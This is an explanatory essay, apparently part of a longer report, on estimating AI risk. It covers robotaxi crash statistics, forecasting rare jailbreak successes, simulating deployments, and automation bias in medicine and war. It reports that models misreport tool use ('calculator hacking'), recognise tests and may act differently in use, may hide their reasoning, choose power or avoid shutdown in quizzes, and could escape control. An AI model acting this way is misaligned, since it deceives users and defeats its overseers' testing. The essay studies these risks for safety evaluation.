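Driverless cars have now covered nearly the distance that the RAND researchers calculated. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had about 180 crashes that injured someone, 82 per cent fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected of human drivers. They had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 or so expected.

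Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that a federal regulator requires, and it publishes the data so that others can check them. The most debatable step is an adjustment for injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police, which Waymo estimates at 32 per cent of the total. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The reduction in serious crashes is even larger, and that figure has no such adjustment.

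The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference in crash rates, according to WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that over roughly 50 million miles, the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Differences this large are hard to explain away, and Waymo's cars are very probably safer than the average driver on city streets.

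The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths would fall just short of establishing with 95 per cent confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

The record also pools many versions of Waymo's software and hardware, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group to analyse. The version now on the road has therefore driven only part of the 271 million miles. Applying the whole record to that version assumes that no update has made the cars worse in any way.

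In November 2026, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, effective on the 11th. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called this an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then restricted its freeway service in other states as well.

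Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the company began offering freeway rides in late 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after people posted videos of its cars driving through traffic cones. It resumed the rides in July with software that it said handled construction zones better, but the cars entered construction zones again.

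The ban does not contradict the crash statistics, which exclude these events. Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. According to the company, the incursions on Highway 101 also caused no collisions or injuries, so they were near misses and would not have counted as crashes on any road.

Even if the statistics had covered freeways, the average could have hidden a serious problem. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through a freeway construction zone, and that Waymo's cars injure people there at 100 times the ordinary human rate. (Both figures are invented.) Human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars 0.67. The construction zones would add 0.04 to Waymo's rate, so the overall reduction would slip only from 82 per cent to 81, even though road workers would be in much more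 danger than before.

The published figures vary considerably by type of crash. Robotaxis had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. This variation does little to weaken the overall case for robotaxis, but it matters to a regulator deciding about one kind of road, who may reasonably give more weight to a fault that returned after a repair than to a good average elsewhere.

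### Extrapolating from near-failures

Developers can measure how likely a query was to make a language model fail, even if it didn't, which a crash record can't show. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same query may lead to a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, developed a forecasting method that uses these probabilities.

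The elicitation probability of a query $x_i$, written $p_i$, is the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. A developer can estimate it by asking the same query many times and measuring the fraction of answers that are bad. If the bad answer is one fixed sentence, the developer can instead calculate $p_i$ directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which takes much less computation.

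One measure of a deployment's danger is its worst query, the one with the largest $p_i$ among the $n$ that users send. This matters most when a person who finds a query that works can use it repeatedly. Another is the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one bad answer appears when the model answers each query once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

The chance that every answer is harmless is the product of the chances that each one is. If each of 10,000 queries has a 0.01 per cent chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent, although a tester who examined any one of the queries would probably judge it safe.

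Both measures depend mainly on the riskiest queries, and a small test set will not contain the riskiest queries of a large deployment. Jones and colleagues therefore look at how the maximum grows. They turn each probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises as $p$ rises but spreads out the very small values. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the highest flood in a century. It holds that, under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values tends towards one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. If they are right, the score of the riskiest query among $n$ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of $n$:

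$$\psi(n) = c + d \ln n$$

They take the ten highest scores in the test set, fit the line to them and extend it to the size of the deployment.

Suppose that the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 per cent and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.01 per cent. (These figures are invented, and the example uses two points instead of the ten.) Writing the probability as $10^{-k}$ gives a $k$ of 6 for the first and 4 for the second. A straight line in $\psi$ means that $k$ shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. That factor is two thirds here, so $k$ is 2.67 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000.

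| Number of queries | $k$ | Probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

Even if the developer saw no bad answers in the test, the forecast is that 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces a bad answer about once in 60 tries.

The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the riskiest query in 1,000 had a probability of 0.003 per cent, about a third of the value in the table, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall by a factor of about six, from 1.7 to 0.3 per cent.

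Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries about each, then made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86 per cent.

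A factor of ten is a generous margin, and many forecasts missed by far more. The average error for all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since nearly three quarters of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. Most of these misses probably concern queries that hardly ever succeed, because the forecast and true probabilities differed by less than two percentage points on average. A forecast of one in a billion when the truth is one in a million is off by a factor of a thousand, but the difference may not change a developer's decision.

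The direction of an error matters too, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The method underestimated the worst query 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72 per cent of the time. The bell curve does badly because ordinary queries determine its shape, and their scores are little help in predicting the extremes.

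In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a single sentence, although a model can express the same dangerous fact in many ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and checked each for a word that indicated the dangerous fact. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would produce such answers more than half the time.

They also tried the method on behaviour that no user had asked for. They gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option gave it more power or kept it from being switched off. The method's forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts based on the bell curve. It isn't clear how far this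 carries over to real use, since a model with a task to complete may act differently from how it answers a quiz.

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. Distribution shift can break this assumption, and so can an attacker who studies the model's refusals and rewords the request. The queries in the main experiment came from a program that didn't adapt in this way.

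The method also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test. Jones and colleagues checked this only up to deployments about a thousand times larger than the test set, because creating billions of queries would cost too much. Suppose that one query in ten million contains an unusual phrase that triggers a different fault. The ten riskiest queries in a test of 1,000 would almost certainly not include such a query, and their scores would not reveal the fault. The line can therefore forecast more extreme cases of a known weakness but may be far off for a separate one.

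### Replaying real conversations

Jones and colleagues had to invent their queries, which may not resemble what people ask. A company with a model already in use can draw on real queries from its users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses its users' past conversations to predict what a new model will do.

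The researchers sample real conversations at random, after removing details that could identify the users. They cut each one off just after a message from the user and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A second model then grades the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about the use of a tool. If 5 in 100,000 replies contain a certain fault, the researchers forecast the same rate after release. Once the model is released, the same grading model checks its real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

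The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are stronger evidence than the others because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved their software between that model's release and the forecasts. For the other three models, they already had the results when they applied the method.

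In 92 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. This counts only misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and cases where the researchers could compare the method with OpenAI's older tests. The older tests were right in 54 per cent of these cases, little better than chance. They consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which are useful for finding weaknesses. But a new model may improve on those prompts and still get worse on the ordinary prompts that make up most of its use.

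Predicting the actual rates was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate, but one was wrong by a factor of 21. It was for a behavior OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

They traced most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools responded. After they removed the effect of those differences, the largest error was a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic, but they can't know what users will ask next month.

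For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts also had no better an average score than the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The forecasts were more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but only 3 of the other 9.

This is less damaging than it may look, because a developer runs these tests mainly to find out about changes. Someone who always predicts that tomorrow's weather will match today's will often be right but will never warn of a storm. But the developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change. A forecast of a moderate rise could be a real warning or an artefact of the simulation, and 20 categories for one model are too few to estimate how often it will be each.

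The researchers also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had been tracking. When they re-examined the GPT-5.1 release, they found that their automated audit would have revealed calculator hacking before users encountered it. This is a single success involving a fairly common fault, and they describe it as limited evidence.

A simulation can still miss rare failures, for the reason given at the start of this section. Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it, while a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten cases daily. As a partial remedy, they suggest sampling risky conversations more often than they occur in real use, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. If a topic makes up one conversation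 in 10,000 and researchers sample it at 100 times that rate, they divide its contribution to the failure rate by 100. To do this, they must already know which topics are risky.

AI agents are harder to test because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another model to simulate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original records and a copy of the code as it was at the time. A third model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. The study used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, so the result may not apply to agents that do other work.

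Outsiders can't normally see a company's conversations, so the researchers tried a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to share them. Tests using WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9 per cent of cases. Their estimates of the rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for tests using OpenAI's recent data. An independent auditor could learn something from such a test, though much less than the company can.

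Developers can also test a system on simulated users. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, tested customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank on simulated customers who react to what the agent says. Across four versions of one agent, the simulated scores rose and fell with the real ones. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator, but the bank also tried the chosen agents on real customers, with good results. The study aimed to improve ordinary service, and the comparison used 250 simulated conversations for each version. By the rule of three, a fault that never appears in 250 conversations could still affect more than one customer in 100.

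### Models that recognise tests

These estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts, describes models that can detect when they are being tested. Such a model might behave well in tests but differently in use.

Williams and colleagues tested how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use by showing it records of its own conversations and asking which kind each was. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of those from real conversations. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Some of the mistakes about real conversations were understandable, because the users were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

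A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted while working. To check this, the researchers had another model read GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In tests designed to provoke deception or cheating, the reasoning described the situation as a test in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

More testing doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test but misbehaves in one in 1,000 real conversations. A million clean test results would put its failure rate in tests below three in a million, but the developer would learn nothing from them about its behaviour in use. Extrapolation would also fail, because the developer would have measured the model's elicitation probabilities in tests, where they are low.

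Replaying real conversations makes it a good deal harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. On three measures, GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test in replayed conversations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. A future model might notice subtler clues, such as a date that doesn't fit or tool output that is too neat. The graders for deception also rely on the model's reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that later models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

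### Catastrophes without a precedent

There is too little data to estimate the chance of a global catastrophe with these methods. The rule of three applies to years as well as miles, so showing with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly chance is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, during which the technology stayed the same. Advanced AI has existed for a few years and changes every few months. The record is even less informative about human extinction, because people can only observe a record in which it has not happened.

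Counting queries instead of years gives a much larger sample, but the rule of three assumes independent trials, and queries to the same model are not independent. Millions of copies of one model share the same faults and may fail together. If a failure depends on a condition that has not yet arisen, a billion safe answers under ordinary conditions may be only weak evidence that it won't happen.

Extrapolation requires milder cases that lead up to the severe one. A model's refusals can weaken gradually, from one bad answer in a million to one in 100, and a developer can follow the trend. An AI system might escape human control without any smaller failures beforehand, or after smaller failures that nobody had thought to measure. To extrapolate, a developer must first specify the behaviour and be able to recognise it in an answer.

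Replayed conversations come from people who were using an older model with older tools. If the new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, such as run a company's servers for a week, no past conversation shows what happens when someone asks it to. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such large changes. Their main method also regenerates only one reply at a time, but a catastrophe caused by an agent might take hundreds of steps, each harmless on its own.

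The methods can still supply part of an estimate, such as a forecast of how often a model would give dangerous instructions to people who ask for them. To estimate deaths, someone would also have to estimate how many of those people intend harm, how many could carry out the instructions, and how many the authorities would stop. Querying the model more will not answer these questions, and the final figure can be no more reliable than the weakest estimate used to produce it.

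## Does human supervision stop a system's errors from causing harm?

A pharmacist who stops nine wrong drug orders in ten reduces the injuries on a ward tenfold. Many plans for using AI in high-stakes settings depend on someone like this, a "human in the loop" who reviews the system's output before it takes effect. If the system errs in a share $e$ of cases and the reviewer misses a share $m$ of those errors, the share of cases in which an error gets through is

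$$e \times m$$

With one error in 100 cases and a reviewer who misses one error in ten, one case in 1,000 goes wrong.

$m$ depends partly on how good the system is. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people wrongly accepted automated advice more often when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose developers improve a system until it errs in one case in 1,000 instead of one in 100. The reviewer now hardly ever sees a mistake and, in this invented example, misses six errors in ten instead of one in ten. The share of cases with an uncaught error falls only from 10 to 6 in 10,000, even though the system makes a tenth as many errors.

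Reviewers also add errors of their own. If they wrongly override a share $r$ of the correct outputs, the total error rate is

$$e \times m + (1 - e) \times r$$

If a system has an error rate of 1 per cent, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of its errors but overrides 2 per cent of its correct outputs would raise that rate to about 2.1 per cent. Algorithm aversion, psychologists' term for the tendency to reject good automated advice, can be deadly. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

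### What a supervisor needs

To catch a wrong order, the pharmacist needs time to read it and information that didn't come from the system, such as the doctor's original note. She has to know enough about the drug to see that 50 milligrams is too much, and the hospital has to let her hold the order. She also needs some reason to check this order closely after several hundred correct ones.

Most of this was missing in two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq involving the US Army's Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft. In March one battery destroyed a British Tornado jet and killed its crew of two, and in April another killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written and did not use machine learning. But its crews had much the same job as a doctor using an AI system, because the machine classified the target and people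 could stop the shot.

In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had the authority to hold fire but hardly any reason to do so. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace that could have contradicted the computer. The Tornado also did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, which seemed to confirm the computer's classification. The crew's training had covered recognising threats more than false alarms.

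Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. The cascade began with an error in an automated decision aid, and the army's practice of defaulting to the automatic settings contributed to it. A more sceptical crew might have saved the Tornado, but the army had given this crew little that would help it question the system.

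Experiments support some of these needs better than others. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to check, which is consistent with the need for independent information. The evidence on the need for time is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, concludes from earlier work that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

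### Doctors and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when other evidence or their own judgement contradicts it. Researchers can measure it by deliberately giving people wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a rating for each mammogram, but the system was fake. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

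| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, still got more than half of these cases wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

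The figures could be better or worse in a real clinic. Radiologists there know that a patient depends on the answer, which may make them more careful. But a product on sale should err much less often than 12 times in 40, and people seem to check less when errors are rare. Nobody in the experiment rated the images without a suggestion, so part of the gap may also come from correct suggestions that improved the readers' ratings.

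Teaching doctors about the weaknesses of AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, which about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower.

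Some of this may be deference to advice of any kind. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy whichever label it carried. A confident but mistaken colleague might therefore cause similar errors, though one colleague could not advise as many hospitals as an AI system can.

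Other trials found much less harm. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced doctors rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent. The very experienced doctors rated 63 per cent as unremarkable in both conditions. This is reassuring about experts, but it rests on 30 readings in each condition.

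*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a larger trial of pathologists, which used a working AI model with its natural errors. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3 per cent. In 12 of the readings, the researchers judged that adopting the model's error had made the pathologist's diagnosis worse. In the formula, $e$ is therefore 2.3 per cent and $m$ is at least 10 per cent, and 0.2 per cent of readings went wrong for this reason. The true $m$ is probably higher, because the strict count seems to leave out cases that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway. The AI still improved diagnoses more often than it worsened them.

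The trials with planted errors show that people respond badly when the advice is wrong, while the trial with natural errors also reflects how often it is wrong. A hospital needs to know both, because a good model may err so rarely that its users do better with it despite their bias. A good average result is less reassuring where one error can kill many people, because it doesn't limit the damage from an error that gets through.

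### Loss of skill

Supervision can also weaken over time if people lose the skill it requires. The best evidence so far comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it in only some examinations. The study looked only at examinations done without the software. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 such examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to look for adenomas themselves.

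The drop could have other causes. The study did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, the two groups differed somewhat, and it did not report how long doctors spent looking. The Polish researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop was larger at centres with higher starting rates. That pattern could arise by chance, because a centre tends to do worse after an unusually good three months.

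A Norwegian trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
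|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed. Six of the 13 doctors got worse between the first and last phases, five improved and two stayed the same, which looks like chance. The trial was also large enough to make a lasting loss as big as the Polish one unlikely among experienced doctors. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after the software arrived were 0.69 times the odds before. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors ran from 0.76 to 1.12, although for a different measure.

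Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear some time after people stop using the tool. Doctors who expect the software to mark polyps may search the screen less actively, then recover the habit when they work without it. Even a temporary loss would matter for safety, because when software fails without warning, the people using it are still accustomed to its help.

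The software may still be worth using despite this loss of skill. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with the software and 36.7 per cent without, a gain of 8 points. If the Polish loss of 6 points is real and applies whenever the software is off, a clinic would find adenomas in more examinations overall as long as it used the software in more than about 43 per cent of them. This calculation mixes results from different patients. The 8-point gain may also be an overestimate if doctors in the comparison groups had already lost some skill through using the software, a possibility Budzyń and colleagues themselves raised.

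### Choosing targets in war

Soldiers decide faster than doctors and seldom learn whether they were right. To study how people take advice on military targets, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a suggestion, which the survey attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. When they could change their answer, they did so 23 per cent of the time.

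People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI deferred to it most. Their estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Because the advice was sometimes right, these estimates show how easily people were swayed, not how well they performed.

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8 per cent chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18 per cent for the public. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, but the description made little difference to the public.

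The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77 per cent of practice answers correct against 52 per cent for the other group, and people who can recognise an aircraft need advice less. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for this, so training may well help. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because keeping one's first answer counted as a rejection, and the number of trials suggests the count included rounds in which the advice agreed with that answer.

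An online quiz can't reproduce the workload of a real operation. The US military's Maven Smart System combines images and other data to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that an army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. They cite a Bloomberg report that US Central Command relied on Maven in the 2026 war against Iran to give commanders information within minutes instead of hours or days. American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

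None of these figures measures how often Maven was wrong or how often its users noticed, but they do show why a constant error rate would not be enough. The expected number of wrong strikes is the number of targets multiplied by $e \times m$, so an army that attacks ten times as many targets with equally good software and equally careful reviewers can expect ten times as many wrong strikes. It would also be hard to keep reviewers equally careful with a hundredth of the staff.

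The most disputed case is Lavender, a system the Israeli army has used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The army denied this account, saying it had no AI system for identifying militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

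Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Outsiders would need records of individual reviews to know which account is right, but human review offers limited reassurance either way. Checking a target's sex would reveal an error only if the system had wrongly marked a woman. And if commanders had accepted an error rate in advance, an analyst who followed the rules would still have let those errors through.

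### Making the combination work

In the colonoscopy trials, people with AI did better than either could alone, because the software can't steer the camera or remove a polyp. The results are less encouraging where the AI could do the whole task. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

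In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to improve how doctors work with AI by having the AI give either the first or the second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone.

A small calculation suggests why it is hard for a supervisor to improve on a more accurate AI. Suppose that an AI is right in 95 per cent of yes-or-no cases and a doctor in 80 per cent, and that their errors are independent. The doctor is right and the AI wrong in 4 per cent of cases, and the AI is right and the doctor wrong in 19 per cent. When they disagree, the doctor is right only about one time in six. A doctor who always overruled the AI would do much worse than the AI alone, and one who always deferred to it would add nothing.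 To improve on the AI, the doctor must be able to tell in which disagreements the AI is wrong.

Doctors can best catch an AI's errors when they know something the AI doesn't. In a test with written cases, both have the same text, but on a ward the doctor can also examine the patient. Such tests may therefore underestimate what human reviewers contribute, at least where reviewers have time to gather that extra information.

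The form of the advice also matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment in which a language model's diagnosis raised doctors' accuracy by 5 percentage points in the standard format and by about 12 with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning may have given doctors something to check. But explanations aren't a dependable safeguard. *AI Consilium* describes another randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the advice did not remove the effect.

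People can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw the AI's assessment and could then revise their ratings. Some changed a rating because the AI's assessment drew their attention to something they had overlooked, which is the purpose of a second reader. Others changed it because they trusted the AI more than themselves. The participants in the aircraft experiments had also answered first, and many still switched to wrong answers, so the method does not prevent automation bias. But a hospital that keeps both answers can later compare how often doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's with how often they corrected a wrong one.

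### Who takes the blame

Some critics argue that a human in the loop often shifts blame and does little to reduce risk. If a hospital gives one pharmacist 2,400 AI-written orders to approve in an eight-hour shift, she has 12 seconds for each and will miss most of the errors, so patients are hardly safer than without her. But every order carries her signature, and when one kills a patient, investigators will ask why she approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The arrangement can even increase risk, because a company that can blame the reviewer has less reason to spend money on a better system.

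Abdelqader and colleagues see this happening in medicine. Vendors disclaim responsibility in their terms of service, hospitals point to the vendors' certifications, and clinicians sign the orders. A doctor is equally accountable for following the AI and for overriding it, usually without being able to see how it reached its answer. The researchers advise clinicians to avoid tools that transfer liability to them without giving them meaningful control, unless formal evidence and governance support the use.

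Defenders of human review can reply that even a poor reviewer stops some errors, and that a person may notice a kind of failure that nobody designed a test for, as OpenAI's staff partly did with GPT-4o. Users who feel accountable for their decisions may also be less prone to automation bias, as Dratsch suggested to RSNA. Removing the pharmacist would not make the vendor or the hospital more willing to accept blame.

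Human supervision can stop a system's errors from causing harm, but only if reviewers have the means to do the job. A hospital can test this by slipping known errors into the medication orders its pharmacist reviews, with a safeguard that stops them from reaching patients. If she misses 40 of 50, her review removes about a fifth of the errors, and the hospital can no longer claim the tenfold reduction it may have promised. It could then give her fewer orders to review or buy a more accurate system.

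## How does one error spread through connected systems and organisations?

When a pharmacist misses a wrong drug order, the harm is usually limited to one patient, but an error can spread much further through machines and organisations that depend on one another. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some of these systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He developed the theory after a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979.

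### Normal accidents

Perrow's theory depends on two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if its parts have so little slack between them that trouble in one reaches the others before anyone can step in. A nuclear plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because one lecturer's illness doesn't stop the other classes.

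At Three Mile Island, a maintenance tag covered the lights that showed valve positions in the emergency water supply, so the operators did not notice that a critical valve was closed. Designers can't examine every such combination in advance, because even a plant with only 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

Perrow did not think that better operators could prevent accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because the two properties make opposite demands on them. Operators need freedom to investigate and improvise when a system is complex, but tight coupling leaves no time for this, so they must follow drilled procedures at once. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, though they may be rare.

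Adding safeguards can make a system less safe, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build complex, tightly coupled systems whose accidents would be catastrophic.

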